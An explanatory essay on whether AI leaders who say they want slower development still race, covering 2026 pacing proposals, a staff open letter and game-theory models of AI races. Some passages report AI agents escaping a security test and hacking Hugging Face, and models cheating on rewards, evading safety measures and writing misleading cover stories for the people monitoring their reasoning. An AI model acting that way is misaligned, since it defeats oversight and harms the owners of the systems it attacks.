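# Can AI leaders want slower development and still race?

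## What does it mean to want a slower pace and still race?

Frontier companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, lead the field, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said within a few days in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. Their companies kept building stronger models. Many observers thought they were still racing, meaning that they set their pace mainly by what rivals did or seemed likely to do.

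Not every technology leader wants slower development. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes some who bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. An executive who thinks that way and builds quickly is acting on his stated view. The puzzle is about leaders who say they want a slower pace but still race.

### The decisions that set the pace

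Companies must decide how much computing power to buy before they make their other decisions about a frontier model, often years before, because training one takes an enormous number of specialised chips that have to be contracted for in advance. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, about fifteen times its annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The contracts oblige OpenAI to pay but not to train any particular model, since the same kind of chips can also be used to answer customers' questions.

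The training run follows. In pre-training, the long first stage, a company adjusts a model on a vast amount of text and code until it is good at predicting what comes next. Later stages shape how the model reasons and behaves. Managers choose the run's date and size, and can change both.

Once a company has built a model, it decides how much to use it to build the model's successors. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI claims its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Researchers call this use of AI recursive self-improvement. In its full form, models would build their successors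 without human help, which they cannot yet do. Customers don't see this work, but it may affect the pace of development more than any product launch.

Release is the decision the public sees. It brings in revenue and shows rivals what they have to match. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut.

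### What "slower" can mean

AI companies could slow development while keeping their existing models running. Rodriguez points out that if they stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's chatbots exactly as before.

A leader can want slower development without wanting a pause, which is a halt to some stated activity for a set or open period. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, while training and technical progress continue. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on social media that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". That compares the actual pace with one nobody will observe. If AI assistance nearly doubles a company's rate of progress, the company can hold back a good deal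 and still improve its models faster than it did the year before. Frequent releases therefore do not refute a leader's claim to be pacing, but outsiders have little to check the claim against.

The mildest kind of slowing is a later release. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research itself would probably not slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This protects people from misuse of the product, but it does much less to stop thieves from stealing the model from the company's servers or researchers from using it to help develop the next one.

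Delaying a training run is a deeper kind of slowdown because the stronger model does not exist in the meantime. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety and security progress fell short. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve future ones.

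A cap on capability sets a level instead of a date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety techniques improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring the level with perplexity and other measures. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, and lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies' scores may not be comparable, because they train on different data and split text into tokens differently, and that the measure may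 miss large gains from training after pre-training.

A cap also leaves companies free to reach the permitted level as fast as they like. Rodriguez describes a related scheme of safety checkpoints. If a company's model shows a dangerous ability, the company must prove it can control the model before making it more powerful, so the delay lasts as long as the problem does. But the scheme depends on good safety tests, and she thinks current tests are not good enough. The dangerous model also already exists when testing begins.

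An industry-wide limit binds every frontier company. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a collective agreement to hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Governments could instead cap the computing power used for any one model and raise the cap slowly. Engineers would get round some of that by doing more with the same chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek rivalled the best American models in early 2025, reportedly with a fraction of the computing power. No company can impose an industry-wide limit by itself, and Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

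A leader can want one kind of slowdown and oppose another without contradiction. For example, asking for a legal limit on everyone's computing power does not commit a leader to delaying their next model.

### Conditional wishes

A leader has an unconditional preference for a slower pace if she wants her own company to go slower whatever rivals do. Her preference is conditional if she wants it to go slower only when the relevant rivals do too. Leaders may differ on which rivals are relevant. One might settle for an agreement among American companies, while another might insist on including China.

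An AI leader's stated preference is what she says she wants, and her revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices. Economists tend to trust revealed preferences more, because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. But a choice only shows how someone ranks the options she actually had.

Ines Vogel, an invented chief executive, runs a company with one serious rival. Each company plans to start training a stronger model in January, but Vogel believes her safety team needs until June to learn how to monitor a model that strong. She would most like both companies to wait until June. If her rival won't wait, she would rather start in January too than wait alone. She thinks waiting alone would be worst because the rival's model would still arrive on the same date with the same dangers, and her company would be five months behind, with less money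 for safety research and less say in how the technology develops.

Vogel is comparing joint waiting with joint racing when she says "I want everyone to slow down", and joint racing with waiting alone when she says "I will not slow down alone". Both statements are true if she prefers joint waiting to joint racing, and joint racing to waiting alone. An observer who watches her start the run in January learns only that she prefers racing to waiting alone. He can't tell how she ranks joint waiting, because she could not choose it without her rival.

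Vogel's position is consistent, but that does not make it right. She relies on the replacement argument, which claims that abstaining changes nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else will do it. If her rival is actually a year behind, she could wait until June and still lead. If the two are level, how much ground she would lose by waiting depends on how much of the research AI does. Rodriguez reasons that a company pausing for a month today gives its competitors about a month, but that if a competitor's AI could do all AI research, the competitor might gain several months' progress in the same time. She says many experts expect this, though nobody knows. In a fourth outcome, the rival waits and Vogel does not. What kind of game the two companies are playing, and whether Vogel would keep an agreement after signing it, depend on whether she would like this outcome even more than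 both companies waiting.

Conditional preferences also come in degrees. Vogel might refuse to wait five months alone but agree to two weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait looks like an example, since in the same blog post Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days if everybody has to do it. But a company that merely wanted credit for caution without slowing down much might do the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if every country joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and guessed that he would not. A direct answer would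 help. If the guess is correct, Amodei wants pacing only under certain conditions and does not want a pause even if everyone joins.

### Four explanations of the gap

Vogel's case shows that a leader could sincerely want a slower pace and still race, but not that any real leader is in her position. There are four competing explanations for real leaders' behavior.

In a **coordination failure**, the leader wants joint restraint and cannot get it. The obstacles include competition law, a US president who rejects a slowdown, and distrust between Washington and Beijing. In an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.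 This explanation gains support when a leader takes the steps his company can manage alone, lets outsiders verify them, backs rules that would bind his own company, and slows further once rivals slow. Amodei and Altman promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would make an agreement easier to verify. By late autumn, however, thezvi judged that the companies were giving less access than they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

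Under the **company constraint** explanation, the leader wants restraint, perhaps even alone, but the company would not permit it. Investors, lenders, the board or senior staff would overrule him, replace him or leave. The best evidence would be a record of a leader who proposed a delay and lost. Without such a record, one could check whether restraint varies with the company's finances. OpenAI's computing contracts and missed revenue targets make the explanation plausible, and the Hindustan Times reports that its investors have grown more worried. However, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September despite a real competitive disadvantage, so the company can evidently tolerate some delay. Staff do not all push for speed either. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a letter in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic,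 Google and Meta asked Washington for tools to slow AI if needed.

**Rationalisation.** Others have talked the leader out of acting on the wish, or he has talked himself out of it. He still says he wants restraint, and probably believes it, but at each decision he finds a reason why this is the wrong moment. Rationalisation is hard to identify because a good argument for continuing and a convenient one reach the same conclusion. In Amodei's "Race to the Top", for example, a careful company can pull others towards safer practices, and has more pull when it leads. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the strategy works to some extent from behind. Readers cannot tell from the argument alone whether this is sound strategy or a comfortable reason to stay in front. Better evidence of rationalisation would be conditions for stopping that move whenever the company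 approaches them, or reasons that change while the decision stays the same. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of why he thinks he would find out in time. There is also evidence against rationalisation, since Amodei once thought slowing down made little sense and now argues for it, whereas someone making excuses for speed would be expected to move the other way.

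On the **insincerity** reading, the leader does not want restraint, and the statements serve some other purpose. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale to a proposal far too weak for the danger. US vice president JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objects that the companies already control their research schedules, and that in September none of them had named a model it would delay. Anthropic has since announced a delay with specific dates, after its shares began trading. That is evidence against the idea that all the talk was for the share sale, though a listed company still has a reputation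 to protect. Private lobbying against rules that a leader praises in public would be strong evidence of insincerity, as would refusing even the easiest steps. A delay that loses customers counts against insincerity, unless the model was late anyway.

Leaders' responses to a change in circumstances would distinguish these explanations better than their current behaviour does. Suppose the main rivals slowed down without any law requiring it. A leader who was racing only for lack of coordination would slow down too. A leader whose investors forbid delay would not, but he would welcome a law because it would take the decision away from the investors. A leader who is rationalising would find fault with the law, perhaps sincerely, and an insincere leader would praise its aims while working to weaken it.

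Different explanations may fit different leaders, or the same leader at different times. Vogel might begin by wanting joint restraint and failing to get it. Expecting to race, she signs a five-year contract for chips and then needs the revenue to repay her lenders. She has to defend the January start to her staff every year, and she comes to believe her own defence. By then she may turn down an agreement she would once have signed, and she could still sincerely say that she had always wanted one.

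## What have AI leaders said they want?

AI leaders warned about the dangers of their technology for years before most of them asked for a slower pace. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which Time printed in full, does not mention the pace of development. A separate open letter that year called for a pause on giant AI experiments.

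Some companies promised in writing to stop if their models became too dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted three of these promises in an August 2026 letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build bigger models outpaced its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each promised to stop development if their AI reached a "critical" level of risk or capability without adequate safeguards. As Sanders quoted them, none of these promises depended on what rivals did, but they all depended on someone deciding that the danger had arrived.

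Altman's public remarks about speed were still vague at the end of 2025. He told the television host Jimmy Fallon that he worried about the "rate of change that's happening in the world right now" (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). Most of the requests for a slower pace came in the summer and autumn of 2026.

### Dario Amodei

In 2023, Amodei opposed slowing down because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying. If developers had an extra year or two before AI became critically capable, he argues, they could greatly reduce the danger by working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue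 the goals their developers intend.

Two things changed Amodei's mind in 2026. Around the summer, he began to see AI progress speed up because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

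Anthropic committed on its own to only one part of his September plan, the independent evaluators, who do not slow development. The parts that would limit the rate of progress require agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. The preference for a slower pace that he stated publicly in September was therefore mostly conditional on others agreeing.

He also set a limit on what he would give up, writing that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026) sums up his view as slowing only to a point where the frontier companies still lead China. Anthropic similarly argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in developing AI. Amodei does not need China's agreement before he would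 slow down, since he says the steps need not come strictly in order, but China's progress limits how far he would go.

By the end of November, Amodei also supported some slowing that did not depend on what rivals did. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily.

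That request is compatible with his view that a general pause is "infeasible and undesirable", because a government could stop one dangerous model while other work continued. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between wanting a way to pause worldwide and wanting to pause now. In June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

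### Sam Altman

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In late July Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI "as the models get more capable". He then said on a podcast that "we may have to" slow the rate of development so that society could prepare. The Capitol Hill remark is closer to a request than the podcast remark, which is a guess about what will be needed. Altman also said pacing was in everyone's interest, which suggests he wanted everyone to do it.

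In August, however, Altman told *TIME* magazine, "I think it is a good time to slow down." He was describing a decision OpenAI had already made about its own work, according to the summary in Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development was caused*. Altman said OpenAI made the decision because a collection of research observations showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that models were pursuing goals their developers had not intended. OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major run of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Altman also told the reporter, Alex Heath, that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", as quoted in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*.

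This is the closest Altman came to stating an unconditional preference, though it covered only part of OpenAI's research. He had other reasons to sound careful. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) notes that he gave the interview after a run of troubles and before the company's planned share sale, and that he admitted to "some missteps as a company". By October, Khaleej Times reported that Altman thought it a good time to slow "model development" without mentioning that he had been talking about OpenAI's own decision, so a reader could easily take his comment for an appeal to the whole industry.

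On 3 September Altman told an interviewer he suspected that advances in alignment and safety would set OpenAI's speed from then on, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). This was a prediction and doesn't show that he wanted to go slower, because a company that cannot control its newest model may have to release it late whatever its chief executive wants. Later that month Altman joined Amodei in saying that AI development needed to slow, but he added that progress would remain rapid.

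Altman also reportedly told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work and that he hoped other companies would follow, although some might not agree. If the report is accurate, he neither made slowing conditional on their agreement nor committed OpenAI to it. Around the same time, he suggested publicly that the leading companies might be close to announcing a pact.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the two men do not want progress to stop now. They said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. They set no condition about rivals in that statement, but they argued that shared standards were needed to keep cautious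 companies from losing ground.

Altman admitted that the position did not come naturally to him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It is hard to tell from the proposal how much slowing he wants. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that he and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respected it. If the limit were high enough, it would be years before it slowed anyone.

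### Jakub Pachocki and Elon Musk

Pachocki criticised the race more directly than Altman did. His essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), opens in mid-2023, when OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and wondering how to alert people.

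He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Aligned AI could protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. But in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

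Pachocki wrote in an essay that no company, including his own, had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and on the day of the essay it published figures on how much AI was speeding up its research. Pachocki proposed that companies coordinate slowdowns as needed, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he hoped the industry would slow down. The action he recommends therefore depends largely on rivals, even though his judgement about safety does not.

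Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pattern in which AI executives and researchers doubt they can safely slow the race on their own and urge governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

Musk agreed in September that AI needed to slow down, but he meant only that releases should come later, and he did not expect research to slow.

### Those who reject slowing

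Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called fears about uncontrollable models a distraction, not a reason for regulation. But he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Huang would therefore accept a far harsher measure than a slowdown once someone had proved the danger. Amodei and Pachocki want to slow down before then, because they think proof could come too late. Nvidia also sells the chips that AI developers train on, so a slowdown might reduce its sales.

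Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has said that developers can add safety features to current AI systems without slowing development. That may be right, but Amodei and Pachocki are mainly worried about future systems.

Other people doubt that a slowdown will happen, though someone can expect the race to continue and still wish it wouldn't. Matt Swalley, a director at the data storage company Vdura, told Khaleej Times that he did not see the race slowing very much. Shady Khattab of the software company Suse said none of the AI companies would stop innovating, and he read their calls as being about governance rather than a halt. Neither man runs a frontier company.

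Some of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people who oppose pacing want AI to move fast by historical standards, while most who support it want AI to move at least that fast but expect it to move much faster if nobody intervenes. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that he and most of the supporters he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Two people could therefore want the same speed, but one would call it acceleration and the other would call it slowing down. However, Mowshowitz supports pacing, and his opponents might describe their own views differently.

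### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text is in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi).

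The signers asked for the ability to slow down later. The Decoder points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Someone who wanted AI development to continue at full speed for another year could have signed without contradiction.

A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave a total of 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

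Many of the signers were senior. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Thezvi's list of key figures includes neither Altman nor Hassabis, and Musk's company is the only one conspicuously absent. Altman did say that OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but OpenAI spoke of a need to slow "at some point in the future", so its endorsement did not commit it to anything that summer.

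The letter does not show what AI staff as a whole think. The researcher Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind together. LinkedIn gives a rough headcount, which includes people who do not work on AI models. More importantly, no one knows why the others did not sign. They might have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. Learning how fast AI researchers want to go would require a survey of a representative sample, and the wording would matter because a question about slowing if every company does it is likely to get more support than one about slowing alone.

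Signers also wanted different things. Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks a coordinated slowdown is necessary for survival because no single actor is willing to stop. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now partly wishes they were harder.

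The letter's vague wording allowed all these people to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that phrases like "emerging risks" could mean almost anything. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people support preparation without agreeing about the danger. If he is right, the letter is strong evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it today.

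Almost all the signers who explained themselves accepted that no company would slow down alone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, did not. He thinks the situation has become so dangerous that nobody at a frontier company should be doing research to make AI more capable, whatever the other companies do. He also expects that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he said he had become much less confident in his disagreement over two weeks.

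### Staff fears about unreleased models

Four months after the letter, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. That is according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

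The sources gave technical reasons for the alarm. Models trained by reinforcement learning get better at cheating to earn their rewards, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch much of this behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

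One option under debate was to keep future frontier models inside the companies, which would delay releases but not necessarily development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Mills did not name her sources, and some of those who described the debates were outside the companies, so it is hard to judge how common these fears are. The sources were also predicting what executives would do, not reporting that an executive had privately said he would rather race.

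### Public and private statements

Nearly all of these statements were made for an audience. Altman's remarks to his staff come closest to being private, but they reached the public second-hand, and the head of a company with thousands of employees can expect a staff talk to leak. Pachocki's night at the office was private, but he described it three years later in an essay meant to persuade. The executives and senior staff Mills quotes by name on the risks had posted their views on social media.

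Better evidence would come from messages, memos or board minutes written before a decision by people who did not expect outsiders to read them. Court cases and leaks sometimes reveal such documents, and former employees can describe meetings they attended. But even private statements can mislead, because an executive may overstate his caution to keep a worried safety team from leaving, or overstate his ambition to reassure an investor.

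People who say that AI leaders privately want to slow down, or privately want to race, are therefore mostly inferring it from what those leaders chose to publish. The public record does show that Amodei, Altman and Pachocki have all asked for a slower pace under their own names, mostly on the condition that others slow down too. In 2026, Amodei and Altman each said that their own company had slowed some of its work without waiting for others to do the same.

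## Can companies that all want to slow down still race rationally?

Ines Vogel, the invented chief executive whose safety team needs until June, wants both companies to wait but would rather race than wait alone. She has not yet ranked the outcome in which she starts in January and her rival waits. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, shows that if she would race even against a rival who waits, no promise from that rival can persuade her to slow down.

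### Two companies

Suppose Vogel's company and its rival each choose Slow or Fast without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including profit, safety and influence. The number for Vogel's company comes first.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel goes slow | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Vogel goes fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

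Vogel does best by matching her rival. If the rival goes slow, she gets 4 by going slow and 3 by going fast. If the rival goes fast, she gets 2 by going fast and 0 by going slow. The rival faces the same choice, so this is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if sure enough that the other will. The game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In one, both companies go slow, and in the other, both go fast. Both prefer the first but can get stuck in the second.

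Let p be the probability Vogel assigns to her rival going slow. Going slow is worth 4p to her on average, and going fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Going slow is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least 2/3. If she puts the chance at 60%, going slow is worth 2.4 and going fast is worth 2.6, so she races, even though she wants both companies to slow down and thinks her rival probably will.

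Her rival makes the same calculation about her, so she also has to consider whether it trusts her. Two companies that are both willing to go slow can end up racing because their willingness is not common knowledge, and each doubts that its rival knows it is willing.

The game changes if the payoff for going fast alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release a stronger model would keep most of the customers for years. If the rival goes slow, Vogel gets 5 by going fast and 4 by going slow. If the rival goes fast, she gets 2 by going fast and 0 by going slow. Going fast is better in both cases, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Its average payoff is 3p + 2, which is at least 1 more than the 4p from going slow, whatever p is. Trust no longer helps, because Vogel would prefer 5 to 4 even if she were certain that her rival would go slow. Both companies go fast and get 2 each,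 although both would prefer the 4 they would get if they both went slow.

In both games, Vogel can honestly say that she wants everyone to slow down, but a promise to slow down if her rival does would be honest only in the assurance game.

Real AI leaders have mostly said that they prefer a joint pause to a joint race, which is true of the players in either game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Neither said what he would do if his rivals had already paused. Amodei's word "enforceable" suggests that he expected someone to be tempted to keep going while the others paused.

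### Five companies

Suppose five companies play the first game, and a single fast rival removes the benefit of going slow. A company that goes slow gets 4 if all four rivals go slow and 0 otherwise. A company that goes fast gets 3 if all four go slow and 2 otherwise. The calculation is the same as before, except that p is now the probability that all four rivals go slow.

If the rivals decide independently and each is 80% likely to go slow, the chance that all four do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, well short of the 2/3 needed for slowing to make sense. Reaching 2/3 would require each rival to be about 90% likely to go slow. A company can therefore race rationally even if it thinks each rival will probably go slow.

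Real companies do not decide independently, since the same law might bind them all or the same accident might frighten them all. If the four rivals were certain to make the same choice, a 2/3 chance that they slow down would be enough again. The example is also pessimistic in assuming that any one fast rival ruins the outcome, since a small company far behind the leaders could race for months without changing much.

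### A rival outside the agreement

Suppose the five companies sign an agreement to go slow, but a sixth developer does not. Discussions of AI usually assume this developer is in China, though it could be anywhere. If the sixth developer could undo the benefit of slowing down by racing, the five should slow down only if they think it at least 2/3 likely that it will go slow or be too far behind to matter. If they put that chance at 75%, each signatory must also be about 97% likely to keep the agreement before slowing makes sense. If they put it at 60%, they should all race, even if they trust each other completely.

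These results depend on a company getting a payoff of 0 if it slows down while someone else races. That payoff is too low if the one racing is an outsider that is far behind. An outsider that progresses partly by copying the leaders might also slow down when they do.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example with governments. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers that just as bad, because China would either lose control too or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that cares most about its own survival accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

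On these numbers, the United States would hold back if it thought China less than 10% likely to go ahead. An agreement that let each country check on the other might bring the probability below that. The example also assumes that building superintelligence first removes the danger from China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions this assumption in the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who seemed to think the United States could build superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack on American data centres could be a rational response from a country that expects to lose the race. Racing looks less attractive if China could attack instead of racing or waiting.

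The case for racing also depends on what people believe about the outsider. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. One is that some other actor is racing or probably will. In an assurance game this belief can be self-fulfilling, because each side races when it believes the other will, which gives the other side a reason to believe the same.

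In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each suspect the other is a type that will never stop. As a simplification, they assume a firm would always prefer to stop if its rival stopped too. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. An outsider that no agreement can reach resembles the type that never stops, but it would be a third player, and the model has only two.

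### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

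A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 minus its hostility towards that team. A team with a hostility of 0 does not care who wins, while one with a hostility of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level all teams share and e is their hostility. But the cut also makes the team's AI more likely to cause a disaster, which matters only if the team wins. With n teams, that happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

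With two teams, a hostility of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Extra teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting corners still adds just as much to its chance of winning. In the two-team case, if hostility falls from 1 to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the danger disappears.

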